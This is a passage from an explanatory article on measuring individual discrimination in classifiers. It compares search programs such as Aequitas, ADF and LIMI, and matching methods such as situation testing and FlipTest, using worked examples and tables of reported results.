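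The method first builds a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others, from the training data. It then finds the unprotected attributes that the protected attribute directly influences and that in turn influence the outcome, and keeps the one with the largest estimated effect. For race in a dataset of law students, this was the law school admission test score, with an effect of 4.75 compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

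The method then temporarily treats the chosen attribute as protected too. If age is the real protected attribute and marital status is the chosen one, a pair can be a single 25-year-old and a married 50-year-old. The search program changes only their other attributes.

Such a pair doesn't satisfy the strict definition because the two people differ in more than age. So for each person, the method searches the real test data for a record that differs only in age and receives a different decision. If it finds one, the two form a valid pair. Otherwise, it discards the invented person.

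In Du and Chen's experiments, each program generated 10,000 distinct inputs. For a five-layer network trained on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the existing programs found about 2,615 pairs on average. With causal guidance, they found about 4,314, of which 649 were initially invalid. The repair step fixed 476 of those.

Across six search programs, four types of classifier and eight datasets, causal guidance improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and took at most about 270 seconds longer. Du and Chen also tried choosing the partner attribute by correlation instead of by cause. The causal choice did significantly better in 831 comparisons, and results were similar in most of the others.

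The gain was often modest. On a Dutch dataset with sex as the protected attribute, causal guidance raised NeuronFair's share of discriminatory inputs from 30.2% to 34.4%. The method also needs a roughly correct causal graph. Du and Chen build the graph with an algorithm that assumes linear relationships. They found that this assumption fit their datasets but acknowledge that it might not fit others.

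### Search yield is not the individual discrimination rate

Udeshi and colleagues report that Aequitas, a search program, "generates up to 70% discriminatory inputs". This figure is a search yield, the share of the program's generated inputs that turn out to be discriminatory, and it comes from a support vector machine designed to be fair. For the same classifier, Udeshi and colleagues averaged many random samples and estimated that 3.86% of the whole input space is discriminatory.

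| Classifier | Search yield of Aequitas | Estimated individual discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 70.32% | 3.86% |
| Ensemble of a random forest and a decision tree | 37.9% | 7.73% |
| Random forest | 34.98% | 8.84% |
| Decision tree | 6.65% | 0.48% |
| Neural network | 2.90% | 0.39% |
| Standard support vector machine | 1.22% | 0.33% |

The classifier designed to be fair ranks worst by yield but only third worst by rate. It discriminates less than half as often as the random forest, but a reader who mistook the yield for the rate would conclude that it discriminates twice as often. No fixed correction would convert yields into rates, because the yield is about 18 times the rate for the fair classifier and about 4 times for the random forest.

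The yield depends heavily on how the discriminatory inputs are arranged. For example, two classifiers might each have a million possible input profiles and discriminate on 10,000 of them, a rate of 1%. In one, the 10,000 profiles form a single compact block. A local search that starts inside the block will rarely leave it, and its yield could be close to 100%. In the other, the 10,000 profiles lie far apart, and almost every step away from a seed lands on a profile with no discrimination, so the yield will be close to zero.

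The yield also depends on the search program. Zhang and colleagues got average yields of 18.22% with Aequitas and 40.89% with ADF. They ran both programs on the same neural networks, so the difference comes entirely from where the programs searched.

Zhang and colleagues also extended ADF to text. They tested a network that labels Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, and replaced each country-related word with other countries. The label changed for 31 of 1,000 original comments (3.1%). ADF then searched around these discriminatory comments by swapping other words for similar ones, and 92.1% of the distinct texts it produced were discriminatory. Only the 3.1% measures how the network treats comments that people wrote, because the 92.1% comes from searching near comments already known to be a problem.

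Group measures calculated on generated inputs have the same limitation. Du and Chen report the group disparity among the inputs each program generated, and they count a higher value as a success for the program. A bank couldn't use this value to estimate the disparity among its own applicants.

A directed search can still prove that the classifier's rate over the input space is above zero. One confirmed pair is enough, and anyone can check it by running the two inputs again. Random draws could easily have missed that pair.

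### What counts of discriminatory inputs can compare

Papers on search programs often report the number of discriminatory inputs found instead of the yield. This number is a reasonable way to compare two programs if both test the same classifier with the same budget and duplicates don't count. Programs with similar yields can find very different numbers of discriminatory inputs. In 500 seconds on the same networks, ADF had an average yield of 42.8%, and a program that generates inputs with a constraint solver had 41.5%. ADF found about 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs because it tested many more inputs.

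Which program is better can depend on whether time or the number of steps is limited. Quan and colleagues combined GRFT's global phase with EIDIG's local phase and compared this hybrid with normal GRFT. With the same number of steps, the hybrid found 23,039 discriminatory inputs and GRFT found 13,079, but the hybrid took 706 seconds and GRFT took 1.8. GRFT is therefore the better choice when time is limited, and the hybrid is better when the number of steps is fixed.

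Counts are much less reliable for comparing the fairness of two classifiers. Quan and colleagues ran six search programs on a network trained on the bank marketing data, before and after repairing it with multitask learning. This repair trains the network together with a second classifier, which is trained to predict the protected attribute, and penalises the network when the second classifier predicts it correctly. One of the search programs, LIMI, uses a generative network to produce more natural inputs, and another, ExpGA, combines explanations of the tested classifier's decisions with a genetic algorithm.

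| Search program | Found in the original network | Found after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 236,844 | 330,882 |
| EIDIG | 257,761 | 323,730 |
| GRFT | 138,389 | 233,889 |
| NeuronFair | 198,884 | 107,467 |
| LIMI | 16,809 | none |
| ExpGA | 9,023 | 109 |

Three programs found more discriminatory inputs after the repair and three found fewer. We can't tell from these counts whether the repair made the network fairer, because each program searches a different part of the input space. In another comparison, GRFT found 72,729 inputs that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair had all missed.

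A count of zero can also be misleading. The same repair on the German credit and COMPAS data produced networks in which no program found a discriminatory input, because the networks gave every person the same output.

Quan and colleagues nevertheless use counts to compare models. They conclude that quantization, which stores a network's weights with less precision so that the network can run on small devices, seems to harm fairness. Their strongest evidence comes from the German credit data, where the number of inputs GRFT found about tripled or more for each set of protected attributes. But full quantization raised the count in 10 of the 16 combinations overall and lowered it in the other 6. Comparing the two versions' rates on the same kind of random sample would test the claim more directly.

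### Retraining on the inputs a search finds

Developers can make a classifier fairer by adding discriminatory inputs to its training data and training it again. The invented people have no true outcome, so someone must first choose labels for them. Udeshi and colleagues suggest using the majority vote of several classifiers. Du and Chen pair each invented person with a real record and copy that record's label.

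Adding every input that a search finds can make the training data unlike the real population, because search results cluster in the regions where the classifier discriminates. Aequitas therefore adds a small share of them first, then larger and larger ones. After each round it estimates the rate again from random draws, and it stops when the rate no longer falls. If the first round lowers the estimated rate, the final version is guaranteed to have a lower estimated rate than the original.

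On the six census classifiers, Aequitas reduced the estimated rate by 43% on average, after adding inputs to the training data equal to about 23% of its original size. The random forest's rate fell from 8.84% to 6.68%, and the decision tree's from 0.48% to 0.027%. These results are convincing because the rates before and after were estimated from random draws, not from the search that produced the added training examples. Zhang and colleagues report average reductions of 57% for ADF on tables of personal data and 60% on text.

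Some repairs work better than retraining on search results. Quan and colleagues compared several on their five datasets, using GRFT to look for the discriminatory inputs that remained. GRFT found an average of 305,820 per dataset in the original networks and 147,134 after retraining on inputs found by EIDIG. Adding copies of the training records with the protected attribute changed and the original label kept, which requires no search, reduced the average to 7,217. Their own repair, which adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's outputs for two such copies differ, reduced it to 2,851.

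Counts are a weak basis for comparing models, but here the gap is very large, and changed copies worked better than search results by the counts from all six search programs. Average accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% for the original networks to 79.9% after retraining on search results, 79.1% with changed copies and 79.8% with the penalty. A network trained to ignore the protected attribute can still use proxies for it, just as it can when the attribute is removed from the input.

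Accuracy fell more in other experiments. For a six-layer network trained on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, Du and Chen found that retraining on causally guided pairs lowered the search yield by 21 percentage points and accuracy by about 5. For logistic regression on the same data, the yield fell by 8 points and accuracy by about 1. They measured the improvement with their own search method, so the drop in yield shows that the network became harder for that method to attack, and it may overstate the fall in the individual discrimination rate.

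The diversity of the inputs matters as well as their number. Researchers tested this in 2025 by retraining classifiers on sets of discriminatory inputs that differed in diversity. Greater diversity correlated moderately with larger gains in fairness and only weakly with lost accuracy. A developer who plans to retrain may therefore have a second reason to spread a fixed budget over many seeds. The search is likely to find discriminatory inputs in more parts of the input space, as well as finding more of them.

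## Pairs made from real records

A tester who holds real records, such as last year's loan applications, can make pairs by copying each record and changing the protected attribute in the copy, or by matching each person with a real person from the other group whose profile is close. Copying requires a classifier that the tester can run on new inputs, while matching requires only the records and the decisions those people received.

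### Flipped records

A copy of this kind is a flipped record, and the tester runs the usual flip test on it and the original. For n records, the individual discrimination rate is

rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ, zᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ, zᵢ′)],

where xᵢ is the profile in record i, zᵢ is its protected attribute and zᵢ′ is the changed value. Each term is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree.

Themis runs this test on random draws from the input space, whereas a set of real records contains each profile as often as it occurs among applicants. Galhotra and colleagues call a score calculated on only part of the input space "apparent discrimination". In the loan example, that would be the 5% over the bank's applicants, not the 20% over all profiles.

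The 8.8% that Verma and Rubin found in the German credit data is a rate of this kind. They trained the classifier on 90% of the records, tested it on the other 10%, and rotated the parts so that no applicant was classified by a model trained on their own record.

Flipping the sex in a record is complicated because one attribute records both sex and marital status. It separates married men from divorced men but groups married and divorced women together, so a tester who flips a woman's record must decide whether the male copy is married or divorced. The classifier's weight is −0.08 for married or divorced women, −0.04 for married men and −0.14 for divorced men, so the male copy scores slightly higher than the woman if he is married and slightly lower if he is divorced.

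A rate of 8.8% is also surprisingly high for weights this close together. In a logistic regression, a difference of 0.06 between two weights can move the probability by at most 1.5 percentage points, so only applicants that close to the cutoff could get a different label. Verma and Rubin do not report how many applicants were that close, but 8.8% would be a lot, so their figure is more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of the classifier.

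Flipping also assumes that the copy describes a possible person. Matching avoids this assumption when both members of the pair are real.

### Situation testing

Situation testing is a legal method that works like the housing audits. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned it into a calculation on existing records. The abbreviation k-NN stands for k nearest neighbours. For a woman whose application a lender refused, the calculation has four steps:

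1. Choose the attributes that may legitimately affect the decision, and use them to measure the distance between people. For a number, the distance is the difference divided by the range of that attribute in the data. For a category, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average.
2. Find the k women and the k men closest to her.
3. Calculate the share of favourable decisions in each set.
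4. Flag her as a possible victim of discrimination if the men's share exceeds the women's by more than a threshold.

Suppose she earns 40,000 and has savings of 10,000, and the data cover a range of 100,000 for income and 50,000 for savings. A woman who earns 42,000 and has the same savings is at a distance of (2,000/100,000 + 0)/2 = 0.01. With k = 5, the neighbours might look like this (amounts in thousands):

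| Woman's income, savings | Distance | Decision | Man's income, savings | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 10 | 0.01 | Refused | 40, 11 | 0.01 | Approved |
| 40, 12 | 0.02 | Refused | 42, 9 | 0.02 | Approved |
| 44, 11 | 0.03 | Approved | 36, 12 | 0.04 | Refused |
| 36, 8 | 0.04 | Refused | 46, 12 | 0.05 | Approved |
| 44, 13 | 0.05 | Refused | 48, 12 | 0.06 | Approved |

The lender approved one of the five women (20%) and four of the five men (80%). The gap is 60 percentage points, so a threshold of 20 points would flag her.

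Repeating the calculation for every woman gives the share of women flagged. Unlike the individual discrimination rate, this share counts only cases in which women did worse, as with the gross measure in housing audits, and it bases each case on a pattern among ten neighbours instead of a single pair.

### The consistency score

Zemel and colleagues proposed a related measure in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). It uses only one set of neighbours per person, drawn from both groups:

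consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) × Σⱼ ŷⱼ |.

Here ŷᵢ is the decision for person i, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable, and the inner sum runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. The five people closest to the woman in the example are three women and two men, and the lender approved three of the five. Her own decision is 0, so she contributes |0 − 0.6| = 0.6. For yes-or-no decisions, her contribution is the share of her neighbours who received a different decision. A score of 1 means everybody received the same decision as their neighbours.

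The protected attribute has no special role in the formula. A lender that ignores sex but uses a fixed income cutoff lowers its score by treating applicants just above and below the cutoff differently. A lender that refuses every woman and approves every man can still score close to 1 if the profiles contain strong proxies for sex, because a woman's nearest neighbours are then mostly other women. The score measures whether similar people in general receive similar decisions, so testing for sex discrimination requires another measure.

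### Past decisions and a model's predictions

Situation testing works on any list of decisions, whether people made them or a classifier did. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini also use it to clean training data. They change the decisions about the people it flags so that a classifier trained on the data doesn't learn the same discrimination.

An audit of past decisions has to compare applicants with similar records, because nobody can ask last year's loan officer to reconsider a woman's application as if she were a man. The officer may have known things that the records omit, such as what an applicant said in an interview, and these can explain why similar applicants got different decisions.

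A gap in a classifier's decisions has fewer possible explanations, since the tester can see everything the classifier received. If situation testing flags a woman, the tester can change the sex on her record and run the classifier again. If the decision changes, the classifier responds directly to sex. Otherwise, the gap in decisions between her male and female neighbours must come from differences in their profiles.

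Iritie and Lenders, in *From Laws to Algorithms*, reserve measures that ignore the true outcome for labels that record human judgments, which may be biased. Whether a borrower repaid is a fact, so a gap in repayment between similar men and women doesn't show that a lender discriminated. The income label in the census data is a borderline case because no single person or institution decided it.

### How many neighbours

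With few neighbours, luck can produce a large gap. Suppose a lender gives similar men and women the same 50% chance of approval. With k = 5, 17% of women would see a gap of at least 40 points in the men's favour. With k = 30, fewer than 0.2% would.

As the number of neighbours grows, they become less similar to the person being tested. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, measured the effect on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. The classifier approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. It never received the applicant's sex, so its rate on flipped records is zero. Situation testing, set to flag any gap above zero, still flagged women as disadvantaged, and flagged others as favoured when Alvarez and Ruggieri reversed the test.

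| k | Women flagged as disadvantaged | Women flagged as favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 250 | 11.9% | 9.3% |

The two columns are nearly equal, which suggests that most of the flags come from imperfect matches near the cutoff. For the 55 women flagged as disadvantaged at k = 15, the average salary and balance of their female neighbours give a total of about $224,800, just below the cutoff. The total for their male neighbours is about $227,900, just above it.

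Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that as k grows, each woman's gap approaches the group disparity. When k is large enough to include everyone in both groups, every woman has the same gap, so the test flags either all women or none. The share of women flagged is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k.

Small groups make this problem worse. Another of their datasets contains 21,790 law school applicants, of whom about 1,830 are non-white women. At k = 250, the non-white women counted as nearest to any applicant are about one in seven of all the non-white women in the data, while the nearest 250 of the other applicants are only one in eighty of that group.

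Iritie and Lenders replace the fixed k with a maximum distance. They measure the distance from each person to their nearest neighbour and set the limit at the largest distance that is not an outlier. A person gets no score if nobody from the other group is within this limit. The method therefore gives both the unfairness among people with a score and the share of people who have one.

Both pairs of researchers also test whether a gap could be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a confidence interval for each woman. For the woman in the k = 5 example, the interval starts at about 18 points, so her gap counts as significant. The formula is unreliable for small sets, however. If all of a woman's female neighbours were refused and all the male ones approved, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 points, as if there were no uncertainty. Iritie and Lenders use this kind of test only when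 each set has at least five favourable and five unfavourable decisions. Otherwise they try a simpler test, which has its own minimum. With five neighbours per group, the woman in the example has too few for either test, so she would get no score.

Significance tests still produce false flags when a tester checks many people. Applying a 5% test to 1,000 refused women can be expected to produce up to about 50 flags by chance.

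### Proxies inside the distance

Luong's distance gives every chosen attribute equal weight, and someone must decide which attributes to include. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the example of a postcode, which may reflect an applicant's finances but may also be a proxy for race. If the distance includes the postcode, Black applicants may be matched mostly with white applicants from the same poorer areas, and the comparison then misses discrimination by postcode.

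Lenders describes a method, developed with Toon Calders, that learns the weights from the decisions. It compares pairs of people within the same group and gives an attribute a high weight if it differs more between people with different decisions than between people with the same decision. If a lender favours men, tall applicants do better overall, but height gets zero weight because it has no connection with the decision among men alone or among women alone. Lenders proves that the ideal solution gives zero weight to any attribute linked to the decision only through the protected attribute.

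The proof does not cover a postcode that also reflects an applicant's finances. Such an attribute keeps some weight, and a person still has to decide whether to include it in the comparison.

The method also changes other parts of situation testing:

- It looks only at a woman's male neighbours, because the question is how the lender would have treated her as a man.
- It chooses k by checking which value best predicts men's decisions from those of similar men, on the assumption that nobody discriminated against the men.
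- It sets the threshold at the top of the normal range of scores for refused men.

The threshold is essential to this version. Suppose an employer makes offers to 80% of equally capable men and women. About 80% of a refused woman's male neighbours received offers, which looks like strong evidence of discrimination, but the same is true of a refused man's neighbours. The threshold therefore rises to about 80%, which prevents most false flags. Iritie and Lenders object that this version treats the decisions about men as fair, although some men may have been favoured. Their own version subtracts the approval rate of nearby women, as Luong's did.

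*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, 2016) uses a causal graph to decide which records count as similar. (This work is separate from the ADF search program.) Lenders explains that the resulting distance includes only attributes with a direct effect on the decision, so one link missing from the graph can change the matches.

Lenders shows this with a 44-year-old from the census data who has a doctorate and works 38 hours a week. The causal graph Lenders learned from the data had no direct link from working hours to income. The ten nearest neighbours by Zhang's distance all had doctorates, but they worked 56 hours a week on average. By Luong's distance, the neighbours worked 43 hours, but only six had doctorates. With the learned weights, all ten had doctorates and the average was 42 hours. But in a second example, where the person was divorced, only three of the ten neighbours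 chosen with the learned weights were divorced, compared with all ten by Luong's distance. The more attributes a dataset has, the harder it is to find neighbours who match on all of them, so Lenders recommends leaving the final judgment to a human auditor.

### Changing the rest of the profile as well

Matching a woman with men who have the same salary ignores the possibility that she would have earned more as a man. In the simulation by Alvarez and Ruggieri, being female lowers salary by $15,000 on average, which lowers the account balance. Their method, counterfactual situation testing, compares the woman's female neighbours with the neighbours of the man she would have been.

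The tester needs a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects each attribute. They work out which part of a woman's salary and balance the model does not explain and keep that part fixed. They then set her sex to male and recalculate her salary and balance. In one example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 becomes a man with $50,796 and $13,852. The classifier would refuse both, because their totals of about $70,000 and $120,000 are far below the cutoff. The change matters for women closer to the cutoff. Among the women whom only the new method flagged at k = 15, the male neighbours in the ordinary test had an average total of about $210,000, the same as the female neighbours. The male neighbours in the new test averaged about $240,000, enough for approval.

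At k = 15, the new method flagged 16.8% of the women, compared with 3.2% for ordinary situation testing. At k = 250, the figures were 31.2% and 11.9%. The new method found no favoured women, as expected, since the simulation only penalises women.

The results for the law school applicants depend heavily on the causal model. The classifier admits people based on a weighted sum of grades and test scores, and does not receive race or sex. At k = 15, the new method raised the share of non-white applicants flagged from 0.9% to 7.3%. The share of women flagged stayed at 0.8%, because sex affects grades and test scores much less in the causal model.

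Combining attributes also made a large difference. Only 0.44% of non-white women were flagged in both the test for sex and the separate test for race. When Alvarez and Ruggieri treated "non-white woman" as a single protected value and compared these women with everyone else, they flagged 7.1% of them. Race had a much stronger effect than sex in these data, so most of the women showed no gap in the test for sex alone.

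The method is only as reliable as its causal model, which nobody can check against a known truth. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the model as something the parties to a dispute must agree on. They acknowledge that using the method where bias is already known "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". If sex lowers salary in the model, almost any lender that relies on salary will produce flags. The share then measures how much existing inequality a classifier passes on, though a lender may still have a good reason to consider salary.

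### Matching whole groups with FlipTest

Nearest-neighbour methods can match the same man to many women. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead matches the two groups as a whole. It uses optimal transport, which pairs each woman with a different man so that the total squared distance between the pairs is as small as possible. Squaring makes one large difference count more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

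For example, three women have 1, 2 and 3 years of experience, and three men have 3, 4 and 5. An employer's classifier selects anyone with at least four years.

| Woman's experience | Nearest man | Man matched by optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 5 years |

No woman receives a different decision from the man nearest to her. With pairs from optimal transport, two of the three women are rejected while their counterparts are hired, a rate of 67%.

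Black and colleagues use the term "flipset" for the women who receive a different decision from their male counterparts. The positive flipset contains women who were hired although their counterparts were not, and the negative flipset contains women who were rejected although their counterparts were hired. Because the matching uses every man exactly once, the two sets are the same size whenever the classifier hires equal shares of men and women. Large flipsets of equal size can therefore reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in hiring rates.

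Black and colleagues give an example with an invented hiring dataset that contains only hair length and work experience. The women in the positive flipset had much longer hair than those in the negative flipset, which suggests that the classifier favoured long-haired women. The rejected women had much less experience than their counterparts. They leave it to an expert to decide whether this difference in experience justifies the rejections.

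Computing an exact matching takes too long for large datasets, and the matching gives no counterpart for anyone outside the data. FlipTest instead trains a neural network to turn women's records into records that look like men's, with a penalty for changing them too much. In tests by Black and colleagues, this approximation varied less between random samples than the exact matching did. But its counterparts are generated records, so the tester must be able to run the classifier on them. Optimal transport also doesn't guarantee that counterparts are similar to the original records. If the groups differ greatly in experience, as in the table, the paired records will too, and the flips will partly reflect that difference.

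### Matching on a propensity score

Medical researchers often compare patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not. They can match patients on the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. For a test of sex discrimination, the score would be the probability that a person with a given profile is a woman. Matching on one number is much easier than matching on twenty attributes, but two people with the same score can have very different profiles. The comparison is therefore fair only on average, and different decisions for one pair are weak evidence of discrimination.

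Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, applied this idea to eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, they could match only 19% of the test records. The group disparity was 19 percentage points among all test records and zero among the matched ones. It was also zero among the matched records in the other seven combinations. They conclude that the classifier treats matched people fairly and that unmatched people are potential victims of discrimination. They then adjust the decision cutoffs for the unmatched people.

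The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The model that produces the matching scores learns to predict the outcome, such as high income, and not the protected attribute. Two matched people therefore have about the same predicted chance of a high income, and a classifier trained on the same data will usually give them the same decision. This way of choosing pairs almost guarantees a disparity near zero. If a person is unmatched, that shows only that the procedure found no comparable person in the other group.

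Peng and colleagues also report only group measures for the matched records. A tester who wanted an individual discrimination rate would have to count the pairs with different decisions, and would also have to report that the rate does not cover the 81% of records without a match.

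## Unrealistic pairs and their effect on the rate

A flip test can compare people who could not exist. A program that draws each attribute independently at random will eventually produce a ten-year-old with a mortgage. A tester who copies a married man's record and changes only the sex gets a woman whose relationship is still listed as "husband". The classifier also returns decisions for these inputs, but those decisions may be arbitrary because it learned from real people, and no applicant will ever receive them.

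Such inputs can be common. Suppose a schema has six values for relationship, two of which are "husband" and "wife". A third of uniform draws will have one of those two values, and each of the resulting pairs will contain either a female husband or a male wife. This attribute alone makes a third of the pairs unrealistic. Starting from real records avoids inputs such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage, but changing only the sex still produces female husbands and male wives.

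### Checking flagged pairs by hand

In their survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that no technique for generating test inputs guarantees that the inputs are legitimate. Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity*, examined the output of leading search programs and found that many of the discriminatory inputs may be invalid. They call for testers to look for valid discriminatory inputs, not just a large number of them. Their evaluation was preliminary, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

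Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, put numbers on it. Their tool generated test cases for an income classifier trained on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They drew 100 cases at random and checked by hand whether the result of changing sex alone held up once they had also adjusted the attributes that go with sex. They report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. Only one set of counts out of 100 fits both rates:

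| | Discriminatory after adjustment | Not discriminatory after adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when only sex changed | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Not flagged when only sex changed | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The simple flip test was wrong about 24 of the 100 cases, but the share of discriminatory cases changed only from 47% to 51% because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A rate can therefore be roughly right even when many of the individual cases are wrong, which matters to a developer who wants to examine those cases or retrain on them. The sample was small, and the errors may not cancel out for another classifier.

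### How the answer changes on one record

One of the false positives was a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship was listed as "husband". The classifier predicted an income above $50,000. When Yu and colleagues changed only his sex, the prediction fell below $50,000. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", it went back above $50,000. The prediction had fallen because of a combination that hardly exists, a woman listed as a "husband", but the flip test counted this as sex discrimination.

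The flip test can also miss a difference. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small hiring program that reads only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a low number is good. The program hires anyone with a rank of 5 or lower, and anyone whose experience minus rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, the college rank of people from one ethnic group is five higher than it would otherwise be.

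Suppose an applicant from outside that group has a college rank of 16 and 12 years of experience. Their experience minus their rank is 12 − 16 = −4, so the program hires them. Changing only their ethnicity has no effect because the program never reads it. If their rank also changes to 21, the difference becomes −9 and the program rejects them.

| Record | Only the protected attribute changes | The dependent attribute changes too |
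|---|---|---|
| Cleaner, "husband", 80 hours a week | Different decision | Same decision |
| Job applicant, rank 16, 12 years of experience | Same decision | Different decision |

Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants and adjusted both ethnicity and college rank in their copies. The decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%. If only ethnicity had been adjusted, the rate would have been zero.

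Changing "husband" to "wife" only requires knowing what the words mean, but adjusting college rank relies on a claim about society. Someone has to justify both that ethnicity worsens college rank and that it does so by five places.

### Generating people who resemble the data

One remedy for impossible profiles is to draw them from a model trained on real records. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, do this with a program called LIMI. It uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into records, and the other tries to distinguish these records from real ones. LIMI then works in four steps:

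1. It generates a million records, runs them through the classifier under test and keeps those with a confidence score above 0.7.
2. It fits a flat surface between the lists of numbers that led to favourable decisions and those that led to unfavourable ones. This surface approximates the classifier's decision boundary.
3. It moves each list straight onto the surface and adds two more lists, one a short distance away on each side.
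4. It turns these lists into records, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes.

For lists of two numbers, suppose the surface is the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 1. The list (2, 1) is at a distance of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1 from the line, so LIMI moves it that far, to (1.4, 0.2). Steps of 0.3 to either side of the line then give the two additional lists, (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04). LIMI searches near the boundary for the same reason as the other search programs, and the generator keeps the records plausible.

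To measure plausibility, Xiao and colleagues use a naturalness score from 0% to 100% that averages two comparisons with the original data. The first compares the distribution of each attribute, so if 50% of real people but only 20% of generated ones are married, that attribute scores 70%. The second compares how pairs of attributes relate, such as whether income rises with age. The table shows the scores of discriminatory inputs for neural networks, averaged over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

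| Program | Average naturalness |
|---|---|
| LIMI | 81.3% |
| NeuronFair | 69.4% |
| ADF | 69.1% |
| EIDIG | 69.0% |
| Aequitas | 58.3% |
| ExpGA | 55.3% |
| SG (uses a constraint solver) | 48.6% |

LIMI scored highest in all seven combinations. But the score describes a whole set of inputs, so a high-scoring set can still contain impossible individuals. It compares at most two attributes at a time, so it would miss a contradiction that involves three. LIMI can also turn a realistic husband into a female husband, because it changes only the protected attribute in step 4.

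Training the generator took 13 minutes on average for tables of personal data, but training one is harder for images and harder still for text. The method also needs enough data. Xiao and colleagues used only 600 records from the German credit data, and there the flat surface matched the neural network's decisions much less well than on the other three datasets. The share of LIMI's inputs that are discriminatory is still a search yield, because the program searches near the boundary by design.

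### Rates on random inputs and on original records

Xiao and colleagues also measured the individual discrimination rate of their networks in two ways. IF_r is the share of discriminatory inputs in a large random sample of the input space, and IF_o is the share in the original dataset. For both measures, they tested each input by changing only its protected attribute.

| Data and protected attribute | Random inputs (IF_r) | Original records (IF_o) |
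|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 7.13% | 16.31% |
| Census income, age | 10.72% | 26.92% |
| German credit, sex | 14.09% | 15.50% |
| German credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.79% | 27.94% |
| Medical expenditure, sex | 7.78% | 11.72% |

The rate on original records is higher in every row, and more than twice as high for both attributes in the census data. This is the reverse of what we would expect if impossible people only added false alarms. The rate is probably higher because real people are more often borderline cases. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a trained model's decision boundary tends to lie close to most real data points. Random draws include many odd combinations far from the boundary, where changing one attribute makes no difference.

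The high rates for age are partly due to the counting rule, since an input counts if any other age changes the decision. The German credit network was 100% accurate because it had overfitted its small dataset, so its rates may not hold for new applicants.

The choice of inputs also affects how much a repair seems to help, so a developer who measures the rate on only one kind of input could misjudge the repair. Retraining the medical network on LIMI's inputs cut its rate for sex by 57% on random inputs, from 7.78% to 3.32%, but by only 17% on original records, from 11.72% to 9.74%. For sex in the German credit data, retraining on ExpGA's inputs left the rate on random inputs almost unchanged, at 14.04%, but cut the rate on original records from 15.50% to 11.20%.

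### Rules and dependent attributes

A tester can also write rules that define which people are possible. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a rule that nobody below a certain age is married. Such rules are quick to apply, but they exclude only the contradictions that someone thought of. They also leave in combinations that are possible but rare.

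Rules for excluding unrealistic pairs must apply to every tested pair, not just the discriminatory ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 pairs are discriminatory, a rate of 8%. If 300 pairs contain an impossible person, including 50 of the 80 discriminatory pairs, the rate among valid pairs is 30 of 700, or 4.3%. A tester who removes those 50 from the discriminatory count but keeps all 1,000 pairs in the total gets 3%, which is too low.

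*Boosting Individual Fairness through Mahalanobis Distances Guided Boltzmann Exploratory Testing* uses the Mahalanobis distance to the training data, instead of fixed rules, to keep its search among plausible inputs. Any such limit can exclude unusual people who do exist, such as a 19-year-old widow.

None of this corrects attributes that should change with the protected one but stay the same when a tester flips it. To correct them, the tester has to decide which attributes depend on the protected one and change those too, as Akash and colleagues did with college rank. They note that for black-box models, nobody can verify that the resulting copies are valid.

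People also disagree about which attributes to change. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man in the census data into a comparable woman by changing up to seven attributes, so that the classifier's decision became unfavourable. Nine succeeded. Fellow students judged the women realistic in all twelve of their assessments, but in six they said the woman was no longer close to the original man. Some participants thought a separated person could still be a husband or wife. Others thought changing the country of origin made the two people too different. The more attributes testers may change, the easier it is to find a different decision, so they should fix the list of dependent attributes before the test.

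Postcodes are a harder case than "husband". Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing an applicant's race but keeping the postcode can produce a combination that almost never occurs, because housing is segregated. Keeping the postcode can also hide discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues recall that in 2016 Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, although it did not explicitly consider race. Changing only a customer's race would not have revealed this.

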